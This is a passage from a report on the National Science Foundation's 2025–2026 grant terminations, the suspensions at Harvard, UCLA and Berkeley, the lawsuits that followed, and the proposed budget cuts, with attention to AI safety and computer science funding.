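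The efficiency argument fits the facts less well. Spending efficiently would require comparing what a project had left to deliver with the cost of finishing it, and NSF has accepted that it did not assess the University of California grants individually. It also had not moved the money from those grants to better projects. The Justice Department attributes this to court orders that required NSF to reinstate the grants, which is a fair reason for keeping the money but means that no other research had benefited.

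### AI literacy, misinformation and deepfakes

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, had three NSF grants and lost one late on the first Friday. The grant funded research on AI literacy, roughly the ability to understand and judge AI systems, and had more than a year left. "This is the one that I thought was totally safe," she told Miller and Zimmer. It is unclear how much of the grant money remained.

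NSF gave her no specific reason for ending the grant. She guessed it was because the abstract contained the word "misinformation". An AI literacy project could easily use the word, since people who understand chatbots are less likely to believe their false answers. If she was right, NSF ended a grant in a field it called a continuing priority on the web page explaining the terminations.

The trigger is clearer for an MIT project by political scientist Adam Berinsky and David Rand, who studies management and cognitive science. They were investigating why people accept or reject misinformation on social media and how to correct it. The project was not mainly about AI, although research on misinformation often falls under trustworthy AI. It was not on Cruz's list, so the most likely trigger is NSF's additional misinformation terms, even though the project's title, "Promoting Accurate Information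 on Social Media", doesn't contain the word "misinformation".

The money left on this grant shows how uncertain the totals are. According to The Tech's *The NSF terminates multiple MIT-affiliated grants*, NSF had committed $881,188 and paid out $513,101, which leaves $368,087. But the grant was due to end on June 30, 2025, ten weeks after the termination, so at a steady rate of spending the team would have had about $44,000 left. Reporting delays of a month or two can't explain the difference. The government's data may have missed some payments, or the team may have been behind schedule and planning to ask for an extension. The loss could therefore be anywhere from a small closing balance to the full $368,087, which would fund about 20 months of work at the steady rate.

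The letter to MIT said NSF was ending the award to "protect the interests of the government". It did not explain what harm would come from letting the award run for its remaining ten weeks.

NSF also ended projects on detecting deepfakes, realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI. A typical detector is a model trained on real and fake examples to find traces left by the generating software, such as inconsistent lighting or unnatural patterns in the pixels. It estimates whether a video is fake regardless of whether the speaker's opinion is true, so NSF's concern about free speech does not apply well to it. A bank could use such a detector to recognize a cloned voice on the telephone.

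Nextgov/FCW and The Tech mention deepfake detection as a subject of the terminated grants but don't identify the projects, so their remaining budgets are unknown. The word "misinformation" or "disinformation" probably triggered these terminations too. NSF's rules required proposals to explain how the research would benefit society, and a computer scientist proposing a deepfake detector in 2022 or 2023 would naturally have mentioned fake political videos. As with the paragraphs on diversity, text written to meet that requirement could later have led to the grant's termination.

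A keyword search was even more likely to flag research on bias in medical AI. A team that checks a hospital's risk software for racial bias, as in the earlier example, can hardly describe its project without words such as "biases", "equitable" or "discrimination", all of which were on the Cruz list. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, one match could be enough to end a grant. NIH ended an $800,000 grant on health inequities among older gay men because "structural racism" was in the title, and reinstated it after a court order. It is unclear how many medical AI projects NSF ended, because it never connected its search terms to individual grants.

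### How much fell on computer science

Grant Witness' *NSF Summary* breaks down 1,043 terminated grants by NSF directorate. It is undated, but its total of $616 million is so close to the figures of May 6, 2025, that it almost certainly covers the same few weeks, before most of the cuts at Harvard.

| Directorate | Terminated grants | Value, $ million | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM Education | 417 | 322.7 | 52% |
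| Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences | 266 | 77.6 | 13% |
| Engineering | 94 | 33.5 | 5% |
| Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) | 85 | 44.6 | 7% |
| Geosciences | 52 | 36.5 | 6% |
| Technology, Innovation and Partnerships | 46 | 62.2 | 10% |
| Biological Sciences | 46 | 28.0 | 5% |
| Mathematical and Physical Sciences | 30 | 6.4 | 1% |
| Office of the Director | 7 | 4.9 | 1% |

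CISE, NSF's computer science directorate, had 8% of the terminated grants and 7% of their value, somewhat less than its share of NSF's budget, which was about 11%. STEM Education had 13% of the budget but accounted for more than half of the terminated value. One would expect this pattern if grants were selected by searching for words about diversity.

The summary lists the amounts as "total value" without specifying whether they include money already spent. The average STEM Education grant is about $770,000, compared with $1.06 million on NSF's official list. Grant Witness's average could be lower because it subtracted past spending, but the two lists also contain different grants. If the $44.6 million for CISE includes money already spent, the directorate lost much less than that.

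CISE's share also leaves out some computing research. A study of how children learn to program could belong to STEM Education, and a robotics project to Engineering. Nextgov/FCW found that the cancelled grants included projects on protecting cyber-physical systems, the broad field that many SLES investigators came from. SLES excluded research on protecting systems from attackers, but apart from the deepfake detectors, these projects are the closest to AI safety among the published examples.

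It is unclear whether any of the 85 CISE grants funded work on robustness, verification, interpretability or alignment, the technical subjects most closely associated with AI safety. NSF had stated no objection to these subjects, and technical descriptions of them are unlikely to contain many of Cruz's terms. The greater risk was that a project's outreach paragraph might promise to recruit women or minority students. Even if all 85 grants had funded safety research, the loss in this first period would have been at most $44.6 million by Grant Witness's count, or about 5% of what CISE planned to spend in fiscal 2024 alone.

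That limit applies only to the weeks when NSF terminated grants mainly because of their topic. The Mathematical and Physical Sciences directorate had 30 terminated grants in the early summary, but by August 29, Physics Today counted 196 that NSF had cancelled or possibly reinstated. Many of the additional grants were at Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, where the government stopped funding for the whole university, regardless of a project's keywords.

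## Grants cut off by university: Harvard, UCLA and Berkeley

In three cases, NSF stopped grants because of the university that held them, whatever their subject. It ended nearly 200 at Harvard in May 2025, then suspended 280 at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that July and 18 at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2026. All three universities had SLES projects.

### Harvard

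In April 2025, the Trump administration demanded changes to Harvard's governance, hiring and admissions. Harvard refused on April 14, and the government froze $2.2 billion of its grants the same day. On May 5, the Secretary of Education wrote that Harvard would get no new grants and would "cease to be a publicly funded institution", according to Harvard's *Amended Complaint* (2025). *Trump deals Harvard another blow in escalating $2.7 billion grant battle* (Binkley, 2025) reported on May 13 that eight agencies had then cut another $450 million. Harvard's federal research funding was $684 million in fiscal 2024, according to *Declaration of J. Shaw* (2025). The larger sums cover several years of payments.

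The government's complaint was about Harvard's conduct rather than its research. The Department of Energy's *To Combat Race Discrimination, Energy Department Terminates Funding for Harvard University* quotes letters accusing Harvard of race discrimination in admissions and at its law review, and of too little concern for the safety of Jewish students. Harvard Magazine's *What Research Is at Risk in Harvard’s Federal Funding Cuts?* (2025) lists projects at risk, including a genetic database on fruit flies and a $1.5 million NSF grant on how guided instruction works in the first years of school.

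More than 100 Harvard researchers received termination notices on one Thursday in May, Sundar reported in The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper. The university's grant software sent the notices, and the only reason listed was that the funding agency had ended the project. By May 21, Harvard held more than a tenth of the grants on NSF's termination list, according to AERA figures.

NSF probably terminated Harvard's SLES award, "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety", too. This is inferred from how NSF treated Harvard's other grants, and the award's fate is not confirmed. SLES projects could run for three or four years, so an award from 2023 should still have been active, and nothing suggests that NSF spared particular subjects. If NSF did end the award, the team went without the money from mid-May until at least September 3, 2025, when a federal judge struck down the terminations.

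It is also unclear what the team did during that time. The students on the project may have continued with little interruption, because Harvard had set aside $250 million of its own money for research that lost federal funding, which few other universities could have done.

### UCLA

On July 30, 2025, NSF wrote to UCLA that it was suspending the university's grants. It accused UCLA of considering race in admissions, failing to prevent antisemitism, and admitting transgender women to women's sports and women-only spaces. The Trump administration soon asked UCLA for a settlement of about $1 billion.

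Shan (2025), in *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value*, counted 280 active grants worth $179 million, half of it unspent. Her breakdown by directorate adds up to $170 million. The subjects ranged from the physics of the Earth's magnetic field to social psychology. The largest grant, $25 million for a mathematics institute, had $5 million unspent and more than a year left.

These suspensions affected a very different group of researchers from that spring's terminations. The table compares each directorate's share of the grant value in the two groups, using the early count of 1,043 grants terminated nationwide.

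| Directorate | Terminations, to early May 2025 | UCLA suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| STEM Education | 52% | Under 1% |
| Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences | 13% | 5% |
| Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) | 7% | 19% |
| Engineering | 5% | 11% |
| Mathematical and Physical Sciences | 1% | 37% |

In one week, UCLA had 65 CISE grants suspended. They were worth $32.5 million, equal to almost three quarters of the value of all the CISE grants in the early national count. If the computer scientists had spent about half of their money, like UCLA as a whole, roughly $16 million was at stake. For technical AI research, then, the greater danger was working at a university in conflict with the administration.

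UCLA's safety award, "Verifying and Enforcing Safety Constraints in AI-based Sequential Generation", was very likely one of the 65, though Shan does not list the titles. SLES is not among the ten NSF programs with the most suspended grants, but each of those had at least four, and UCLA may have had only one SLES award. The project's other half, at Illinois, was not suspended. Shan found 83 suspended grants that were shared with other universities in this way, more than a quarter of the total, so many researchers elsewhere had partners who suddenly couldn't pay their students.

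The interruption was short. On August 12, Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, ordered NSF to restore the grants.

### Berkeley

NSF gave Berkeley a different reason in a letter of April 13, 2026, alleging that the leaders of 18 projects had failed to disclose foreign funding. The grants were worth nearly $21 million, according to an investigation by the local outlet Berkeleyside that the news station WTOP carried. The loss was probably smaller, because many researchers had already spent most of their money.

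Researchers have to tell NSF what other support they have or have applied for. Foreign money doesn't disqualify them, but if the list is incomplete, reviewers can't judge whether someone has time for a project or whether another funder already pays for it. Jason Bossie, NSF's head of award management, wrote that Berkeley had put the merit review process at risk. NSF sometimes called the university's actions "misconduct", and it refused to give Berkeley a chance to correct the problem, saying the university had failed to act on earlier concerns.

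So far there is little evidence for this. NSF named a country for each grant, mostly allies such as the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and China only once. It would not tell reporters what the allegations were based on. Markita Landry, a chemist who was two thirds of the way through a $600,000 grant on editing plant genes, said she knew of no connection she had with the United Kingdom. Ari Krakowski, whose grant paid for museum exhibits designed with Indigenous youth, could only guess that an American foundation that once supported her had received money from Germany. Researchers can forget old grants, so these accounts don't settle the matter, but NSF could easily have told both women which payment it meant.

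Noam Ross of Grant Witness suspects NSF had another motive, to find a new way to target a university system whose faculty had beaten it in court. He pointed out that two of the 18 grants were among those NSF had ended in 2025 and then had to restore as a result of the researchers' lawsuit. The other 16 grants fit his theory less directly, though NSF could target the university without limiting itself to the plaintiffs' grants.

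One of the 18 grants paid for AI research on autonomous driving, and it is not known whether it came from SLES. Another NSF program seems more likely, because many of them fund work on self-driving cars. However, Berkeley was a partner in two first-round SLES projects, one on power systems and one on robots in unknown environments, and a journalist might describe the second as research on driving. The grant could also belong to the second SLES round, whose full list of awards is uncertain.

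NSF's guide normally limits a suspension to 60 days, which would have ended in mid-June. Berkeley's researchers were preparing documents in the hope of a reversal, but it is unclear whether they got one. Some scientists there had already begun to avoid sensitive topics in their applications and to hire more slowly, in case they lost promised funding.

The same spring, NSF limited funding to Harvard, Princeton, Duke and Yale, according to a Nature report cited by WTOP. Sella, Arsenault and colleagues report in *NSF Lifts Grant Hold on Harvard After Media Inquiries* that NSF released some of the grants after journalists asked about them. No court was involved, and a university with less press attention might have waited longer.

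### Which court can hear a grant dispute

Most of the lawsuits over these grants depend on whether a grant is a contract. Under the Tucker Act of 1887, anyone who wants more than $10,000 from the federal government for a broken contract has to sue in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. That court can award money, but it generally can't order an agency to restart a research program. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to act on reasoned grounds, a federal district court can cancel an agency's unlawful decision.

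A laboratory needs the second remedy because compensation that arrives after three years of litigation doesn't bring back a postdoc who left in the first month. The university is the grant's legal recipient, so the principal investigator has no contract with NSF and may have no claim in the Court of Federal Claims if the university prefers not to sue.

The Supreme Court addressed the question on August 21, 2025, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, a case about medical research grants. A district judge had ordered NIH to restore hundreds of grants. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court put that part of his order on hold, because challenges to the terminations probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. A different majority left in place the part that struck down NIH's internal guidance on what to stop funding. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, the only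 member of both majorities, accepted that this could mean two lawsuits in two courts.

The government also argued that if an agency has to resume payments and later wins the case, the universities will have spent the money and the government is unlikely to get it back. The Supreme Court gave weight to this. The researchers respond that experiments, jobs and doctoral projects are just as hard to recover, and the four dissenting justices thought this harm was greater.

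The order was provisional and concerned NIH, but lower courts applied it to NSF. The order did not settle what should happen when a researcher's main complaint is that the government punished an opinion.

### Thakur v. Trump

Six researchers at the University of California (UC) brought this case in June 2025 on behalf of their colleagues across the UC system. UC itself did not join. Their main claims were that NSF and other agencies violated the Administrative Procedure Act by sending form letters with no explanation specific to the grant, and violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by ending grants because they seemed to promote diversity.

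A notice dated May 2, 2025, illustrates the first claim. LSMCE (2025), a center at Indiana University that helps minority students enter science, posted the text it received. NSF wrote that it had "carefully and individually reviewed" each award, but gave no reason beyond its current priorities. NSF's later admission about the keyword search contradicts its statement about individual review, at least for the UC grants.

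Judge Lin sided with the researchers on both claims on June 23, 2025, and issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. NSF restored 114 awards within a week. They were spread over far more institutions than UC's ten campuses, which suggests that some belonged to UC's partners in shared projects. Some projects could not simply resume, and NSF's web page about the terminations addressed what a university should do if the principal investigator of a reinstated award had left.

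When NSF froze the UCLA grants five weeks later, it argued that the injunction covered terminations and that these were only suspensions. Lin rejected this argument, holding that indefinitely suspending a grant was the same as terminating it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration again suspends UC Berkeley research grants*. On NSF's reading, the agency could have complied with the injunction and still stopped all the same payments by calling the terminations suspensions.

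In September 2025, Lin issued a second injunction that extended the protection to grants from more agencies, including NIH, which had suspended over $500 million at UCLA. NIH told the court that it specifically targeted grants to researchers on UC's campuses, Higher Ed Dive reported.

The injunctions have largely survived on the free-speech claim. An appeals court refused to pause the first injunction on the same day as the Supreme Court's NIH order, and it largely sided with the researchers again in May 2026. The government wants the Supreme Court to review that decision. Besides its arguments about priorities and subsidies, the government maintains that these are contract disputes. The claim about form letters is more vulnerable because it closely resembles the kind of complaint the Supreme Court sent to the Court of Federal Claims. As of July 2026, both sides were waiting for Lin's final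 ruling on the First Amendment.

The Berkeley suspensions would be a harder test for her orders. Claudia Polsky, a Berkeley law professor who represents the researchers, said that freezing a grant the court had restored might violate the injunction. NSF gave mostly boilerplate explanations, but it named a country for each grant and accused the researchers of breaking a rule. A judge would have to decide whether naming a country, such as Germany, is a specific enough reason. The injunction probably won't help a researcher if NSF can show that they hid foreign money.

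### Harvard's lawsuit

Harvard sued in its own name on April 21, 2025, in the federal court in Boston. It claimed the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing it for refusing to change what it taught and whom it hired. It also relied on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars race discrimination, including some forms of antisemitism, in federally funded programs. Title VI lets the government cut off funding to a university that discriminates, but only after seeking voluntary compliance, holding a hearing and notifying Congress, and only for the program where the discrimination took place.

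The government answered that it did not need Title VI because it was relying on the priorities clause in the grant terms. The administration had made it a priority not to fund institutions that tolerate antisemitism. The government also argued that the case was a contract dispute in the wrong court, and that no university has a right to taxpayers' money. Its underlying concern had some basis. The Supreme Court had found Harvard's admissions system unlawful in 2023, and a Harvard task force had documented hostility toward Jewish students.

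Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard on September 3, 2025. She accepted that antisemitism was a real problem at Harvard but found little connection between it and the research that had lost its funding. She concluded that the government had retaliated against Harvard for protected speech and had not followed the procedures Title VI requires. She held that she could not decide whether the termination letters were arbitrary because, under a Supreme Court order from two weeks earlier, that question belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. She canceled the letters on the constitutional claim instead.

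Agencies began to reinstate Harvard's grants that month. The government appealed in December 2025, and the state of the appeal is uncertain.

### The states and the associations

Two other lawsuits tried to restore NSF grants across many universities. A group of states led by New York sued in May 2025, arguing that Congress had instructed NSF to broaden participation in science, so the agency could not drop that goal by changing its priorities. On August 1, Judge John Cronan declined to restore the grants while the case continued. He thought that the claims about individual grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, and that the new priorities still allowed the work Congress wanted.

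A coalition of scientific associations and unions sued in Washington in June, and Democracy Forward published the complaint. Judge Jia Cobb denied the coalition's request for an injunction in September (The Register, *Court lets NSF keep swinging axe at $1B in research grants*, 2025). She acknowledged that losing a grant could seriously disrupt laboratories and jobs. But the Supreme Court had by then issued its NIH order, and she thought she probably had no power over the individual terminations.

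| Case | Who sued | Effect on NSF grants | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur v. Trump | UC researchers | 114 awards restored in June 2025, then the UCLA grants in August | Government petition to the Supreme Court; final free-speech ruling awaited in July 2026 |
| Harvard's lawsuit | Harvard | Terminations cancelled in September 2025 | Government appealed in December 2025 |
| New York v. National Science Foundation | States | None restored by the August 2025 ruling | Uncertain since that ruling |
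| American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation | Associations and unions | None restored by the September 2025 ruling | Uncertain since that ruling |

The states' later victory in Massachusetts, on the government-wide termination rule, did not reopen the grants of 2025 either.

### Why a California researcher could recover a grant

Suppose two computer scientists, one at UC Davis and one at Ohio State, had similar grants and received the same form letter in April 2025. The Davis researcher belonged to the class in Thakur v. Trump, so she could have her grant back by July without hiring a lawyer or persuading her university to sue.

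Her colleague in Ohio had no such order to rely on, because Lin's injunction protected UC researchers and no comparable class existed elsewhere in the country. His university could have sued for the unpaid money in the Court of Federal Claims, but it would have risked antagonizing an agency that funded hundreds of its other projects. He could have brought a free-speech case on his own, but he would have had to pay for years of litigation over a grant that might have had $200,000 left.

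Timing also helped the California plaintiffs, who won their injunction two months before the Supreme Court's NIH order. The associations were still waiting for a ruling when the order came. The California plaintiffs had also centered their case on the First Amendment, which gave the appeals court a reason to treat it as something other than a contract dispute.

That argument is strongest for the grants NSF ended because of words about diversity. A grant on verifying neural networks expresses no obvious political view, so if NSF had ended one at Ohio State by mistake, the researcher would have had a weaker claim to get it back than someone who studied racial inequality. The UCLA researchers with technical grants avoided this problem because NSF had used a different form letter to stop their funding. At Harvard, the speech at issue was the university's own.

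## The proposed budget cuts and the fall in new awards

The terminations ended existing grants, and the administration's budget proposals threatened future ones as well. Congress mostly rejected the proposals, but new awards fell anyway. For fiscal 2026, the White House requested $3.9 billion for NSF and Congress provided $8.75 billion. With about two weeks left in the fiscal year, NSF had committed $6.3 billion.

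### The request for fiscal 2026

NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* (2025) is dated May 30, 2025, six weeks after the first mass terminations. It requested $3.9 billion, 56.9% less than the $9.06 billion Congress had provided for fiscal 2025. The cut is sometimes given as 55%, based on a second total in NSF's *National Science Foundation Summary Table* that includes visa fees, donations and other money outside the annual spending bills.

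According to the Congressional Research Service, the proposed budget would have cut the Engineering and STEM Education directorates by 75% each. It would have cut CISE, the computer science directorate, by 65%, from $989 million to $346 million.

No president had proposed a similar cut since at least 2008, when the list of requests and appropriations in NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) begins. The largest cut proposed before then was for fiscal 2020, about one-eighth below the previous year's budget. Congress raised NSF's budget after all four of the first Trump administration's requests, and it gave the Biden administration less than it asked for every time. Widder (2026), who has spent a career arguing for the agency, concludes in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that NSF lost its standing with the White House while the appropriations committees kept defending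 it.

### Research on AI and research that uses AI

The administration presented AI as an exception to the cuts, with funding "maintained at current levels". NSF's AI table supports this for total AI funding but not for computer science.

| Directorate | AI spending, 2024 plan, $ million | 2026 request, $ million | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISE | 342.2 | 284.5 | −17% |
| Engineering | 77.8 | 83.2 | +7% |
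| Mathematical and Physical Sciences | 73.1 | 90.1 | +23% |
| Technology, Innovation, and Partnerships | 72.2 | 72.2 | None |
| STEM Education | 35.0 | 35.0 | None |
| Biological Sciences | 20.0 | 50.0 | +150% |
| Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences | 12.4 | 15.0 | +21% |
| Geosciences, including polar programs | 2.0 | 24.2 | About twelvefold |
| Integrative Activities | 1.0 | 1.0 | None |
| Total | 635.7 | 655.2 | +3% |

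The proposed budget would have cut CISE's annual AI funding by $57.6 million, nearly three times what NSF and its partners planned to spend on SLES over two years. The other directorates would have gained a total of $77.2 million.

Grants to a biologist who trains a model to predict the shape of proteins and to a computer scientist who studies why models give confident wrong answers both count as AI spending. The biologist may have no reason to ask whether the model is safe. If NSF moves $30 million from the second kind of project to the first, its total AI spending stays the same, but it funds less research on how AI systems work and fail.

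The directorates are only a rough guide to this difference. CISE funds some applications of AI, and Engineering funds work on robots and control systems, the fields many SLES investigators came from. So the loss to research on AI itself could have been larger or smaller than $57.6 million.

The rest of computer science would have faced much deeper cuts than AI. In the 2024 plan, AI made up 35% of CISE's budget. According to the totals in NSF's summary tables, it would have made up 82% in 2026. Funding for everything else would have fallen by about 90%, from $647 million to $62 million, although NSF notes that its AI figures may overlap with those for other topics. SLES projects borrowed many of their methods from fields outside AI, such as the mathematical verification of software. A university could have lost its experts in these methods even if it kept its machine learning grants.

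### What Congress enacted

The Senate Appropriations Committee approved $9.0 billion for NSF in July 2025, and its House counterpart approved $7.0 billion in September. Zhang (2025) reports in *Where Congress is Splitting from Trump on Science Funding* that both parties supported the Senate proposals, while only Republicans supported the House ones.

Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026) reports that the House approved a final bill on January 8, 2026, and the Senate a week later. The bill became Public Law 119-74, according to the House Science Committee (2026), and gave NSF $8.75 billion, 3.4% less than Congress had approved for 2025. The actual reduction was under 1%, because the president had cancelled $234 million that Congress had set aside for construction in the 2025 budget.

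| Account | 2025, $ million | 2026 request, $ million | 2026 law, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 7,177 | 2,988 | 7,177 |
| STEM Education | 1,172 | 288 | 938 |
| Construction | 234, later cancelled | 251 | 251 |
| Running costs | 448 | 355 | 355 |
| Whole agency, with smaller accounts | 9,060 | 3,903 | 8,750 |

Congress kept the research account exactly level but cut the account for running costs by 21%, as the administration had proposed. The running-costs account pays the staff who choose and manage the grants, and the Senate committee had wanted to keep almost all of its funding. Senate Democrats expected the law to support 10,000 new awards, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*.

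### How many new grants NSF made

Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, reported that Grant Witness had counted 6,200 new NSF grants for the fiscal year by September 17, 2026. The count had been 8,600 at the same point in 2025 and above 10,000 in each of the four years before that.

Other counts for 2025 differ, but all show a fall. AIMBE (2026), an association of biomedical engineers, cites 8,377 from NSF's financial report, and R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough’* (2026) gives about 8,800. In its 2027 request, NSF estimated 7,400 "competitive awards", which include fellowships and conferences as well as research projects.

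| Fiscal year | New awards | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 11,000 | R&D World |
| 2025 | 8,377 | AIMBE |
| 2025 | About 8,800 | R&D World |
| 2026, to September 17 | 6,200 | Quinn |

The most detailed explanation of the fall in new awards is an August 2026 investigation by *Nature*, which *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026) summarized for Chinese readers. *Nature* expected the NSF to make about 6,100 awards in the whole year, 46% below the average for 2021 to 2024 and the fewest since the early 1980s.

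It is unclear how many of these awards came from CISE. Every directorate made fewer, but the drop was uneven. The social science directorate had made only 84 awards by August, about 11% of its usual number, mostly in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making. Sociology, economics and political science got none. In the physical sciences, awards fell most sharply in astronomy and materials science and less in physics, according to *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026). AI appears to have been one of the safer subjects for social scientists, but that doesn't show how computer scientists fared.

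Researchers also submitted fewer proposals. NSF had expected more than 46,500 in fiscal 2024 and estimated 38,700 for 2025, about 17% fewer. This can't be the main cause of the fall in new awards, because NSF's estimated success rate also fell, from about 28% to 19%.

### Paying for grants up front

Part of the fall comes from a change in when NSF pays. It used to fund many projects as continuing grants, paid in yearly installments. NSF staff told Nature that in most cases they must now commit the full amount of a new grant at the start. Grant Witness found that NSF was also paying off the remaining installments on older grants.

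Suppose a program has $9 million a year and funds three-year projects at $900,000 each, paid in annual installments of $300,000. Each year it owes $6 million for the 20 projects that began in the previous two years, and the remaining $3 million covers the first installments of ten new ones.

If the program switches to paying up front, it can make the change gradually or all at once:

- **Gradually.** In the first year it still owes $6 million on old projects, and the remaining $3 million pays for only three new ones. In the second year it owes $3 million and can start six or seven. From the third year it owes nothing and starts ten again.
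- **All at once.** In the first year it pays off everything it owes on old projects, which takes the whole $9 million, so it starts none. It is back to ten in the second year.

In either case, the program loses about ten new projects, a full year's worth, even though it spends $9 million every year. Fiscal 2025 fits this pattern fairly well. NSF funded fewer new projects that year, although its tables show that it spent $7.41 billion from the research account, slightly more than the $7.18 billion Congress had appropriated. The extra money was presumably left over from earlier years.

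If this were the only change, the number of awards would recover within a couple of years. Researchers with new grants would also have slightly more secure funding, since NSF could no longer cut it just by releasing a smaller installment, though it could still terminate the grant. SLES awards were standard grants, so a similar program would already fund its grants this way.

The White House budget office pushed agencies toward up-front funding in 2025 and 2026, according to *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026), a report from FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies. Congress opposed heavy use of up-front funding and set limits on it, but the dispute was mainly about medical research at NIH. An NSF spokesperson told Nature that the agency was focusing on longer and larger awards.

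### The billion dollars in a central account

NSF funding slowed in fiscal 2026. Nature attributed most of that year's drop to $1 billion that NSF had put into a central account, where its ordinary programs couldn't use it. An anonymous NSF employee said most of the money was for an initiative to support fields such as advanced materials and AI. Galileo's *Trump taglia i finanziamenti alla ricerca di base* (2026), an Italian report on the same investigation, calls the initiative Grand Research Challenges and says it came from the White House. NSF did not directly answer Nature's questions about the money. Neal Lane, who ran NSF under President Clinton, said that holding back so much in one year was unprecedented.

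NSF estimated that the average research grant in 2025 was worth $192,400 a year for three years, or about $577,000. A billion dollars would pay for roughly 1,700 of these, about two thirds of the drop that Nature expected between 2025 and 2026. The actual number would be lower, because NSF would have spent some of the money on facilities or on installments of earlier grants.

The budget figures for biology fit this explanation. In its April 2026 budget appendix, the White House (2026) put NSF's spending on biological sciences at $801 million in 2025 and estimated $598 million for 2026. Congress had kept the research account level, so a drop of a quarter in one directorate means NSF planned to spend the difference elsewhere.

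NSF can still spend its unspent 2026 research money in fiscal 2027 because the research account has two-year funding, Quinn reported. Some of it may reach AI researchers through new programs. But it may come a year too late for a laboratory that needed a grant in the summer of 2026 to pay a student.

### Staff cuts and slow approvals

NSF also had little time to make awards. The government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and then ran on temporary funding until the end of January. In late February, Nature reported that the White House budget office was restricting funds at NSF, NIH and NASA, according to Fierce Biotech's *Despite boosted funding, NIH still slow to award grants* (2026). NSF's program staff had to submit all new awards for final processing by August 3, which left them about six months with a known budget, possibly less if the money arrived late.

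The administration had also cut NSF's workforce, and the smaller budget for running costs made it harder to replace people. Even before that budget passed, the Congressional Research Service had asked whether NSF could still carry out its legal duties with fewer staff. The effect of the staff losses on new awards is hard to separate from other causes. About 400 awards were waiting for final processing in mid-August, too few to explain a shortfall of thousands, but staff losses may also have delayed proposals at earlier stages.

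NSF's limits on funding to Harvard, Princeton, Duke and Yale in the spring of 2026 can explain even less of the national total, though they mattered a great deal to computer scientists at those universities.

### The cap on indirect costs

NSF's attempt to cap indirect costs at 15% would have shrunk grants to universities with higher negotiated rates. For a project with $600,000 in direct costs at a university with a 50% rate, NSF pays another $300,000 for shared expenses, or $900,000 in total. Under the cap, it would pay $90,000 for shared expenses, or $690,000 in total.

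Under the cap, NSF could fund about 30% more projects of this kind with the same money, but the university would still have to find the other $210,000. A machine learning laboratory needs electricity and cooling for its computers whatever rate NSF pays, and a university that can't cover such costs may turn down the grant or hire fewer people.

A court struck down the cap on indirect costs, so it had little lasting effect on what NSF funded. Congress also told agencies not to change the rules on indirect costs, according to FABBS, but the administration proposed a 15% cap again in the health department's 2027 budget.

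### NSF without a director or a board

Sethuraman Panchanathan resigned as NSF director on April 24, 2025. Brian Stone, previously the chief of staff, has performed the director's duties since then without Senate confirmation. In April 2026 the administration dismissed the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies. Congress had made this easier in 2012, when it dropped the requirement that the Senate confirm the board's members. FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) pointed out that the House bill for fiscal 2027 still raised the board's budget by $50,000.

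NSF moved money into the central account and stopped most funding of social science in a year when it had no permanent director and, from April, no board. Their absence changed who could object to such decisions, but no public evidence ties a particular grant decision to either departure.

Stone (2026) announced in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* that NSF was also combining its funding opportunities into fewer, simpler ones. The agency has published a dozen new calls, worth $1.5 billion, for basic research in fields that include computing. A spokesperson told FedScoop, in *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*, that the money depended on Congress. SLES set aside money for safety research, but under a broad call, safety proposals compete with all other computing proposals.

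Another $1.5 billion over ten years is for X-Labs, an initiative for independent research teams that work full time toward agreed milestones. Its first topics are scientific instruments and quantum technology.

### Fiscal 2027

In April 2026 the White House asked for almost the same NSF budget again. It requested $3.96 billion, about 55% less than Congress had just enacted, plus $900 million for an Antarctic research ship. CISE would get $346.3 million, the same as in the previous request and 63% less than in NSF's 2025 plan. NSF would close the social science directorate and keep only the grants that fit the administration's priorities. Studies of how people use and trust AI systems would then need funding from another part of the agency.

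The proposed AI total was also the same, $655.2 million, but this time it was a 32% cut from the 2025 plan. In that plan, NSF had raised AI spending to $965.2 million, about 50% more than in 2024, while CISE's total budget fell by 6%. The agency may have moved money from other subjects to AI or begun to count more of its projects as AI. The summary tables contain no explanation. If much of the increase came from relabeling, the 32% figure overstates the cut.

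NSF also estimated what the request would mean for applicants:

| | 2025 plan | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive awards | 7,400 | 2,900 |
| Research grants | 5,800 | 2,100 |
| Success rate for research grants | 18% | 7% |
| Graduate students supported | 40,200 | 13,000 |
| Postdocs supported | 4,500 | 1,000 |

Under the proposed budget, research grants would fall by 64%, a larger percentage than NSF's overall budget, partly because NSF still has telescopes, ships and polar stations to run. Research infrastructure would take up 34% of NSF's regular budget, up from 22% in 2025. In CISE, NSF's computing directorate, the money left after infrastructure would fall from $797 million to $250 million.

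The administration wants to move AI and quantum research toward applied work at the Departments of Energy and Defense, according to R&D World. The administration's case for a smaller NSF is stronger in AI than in most sciences because companies now pay for so much of the research, but it is weaker for safety research, for the reasons participants in the SLES workshop gave.

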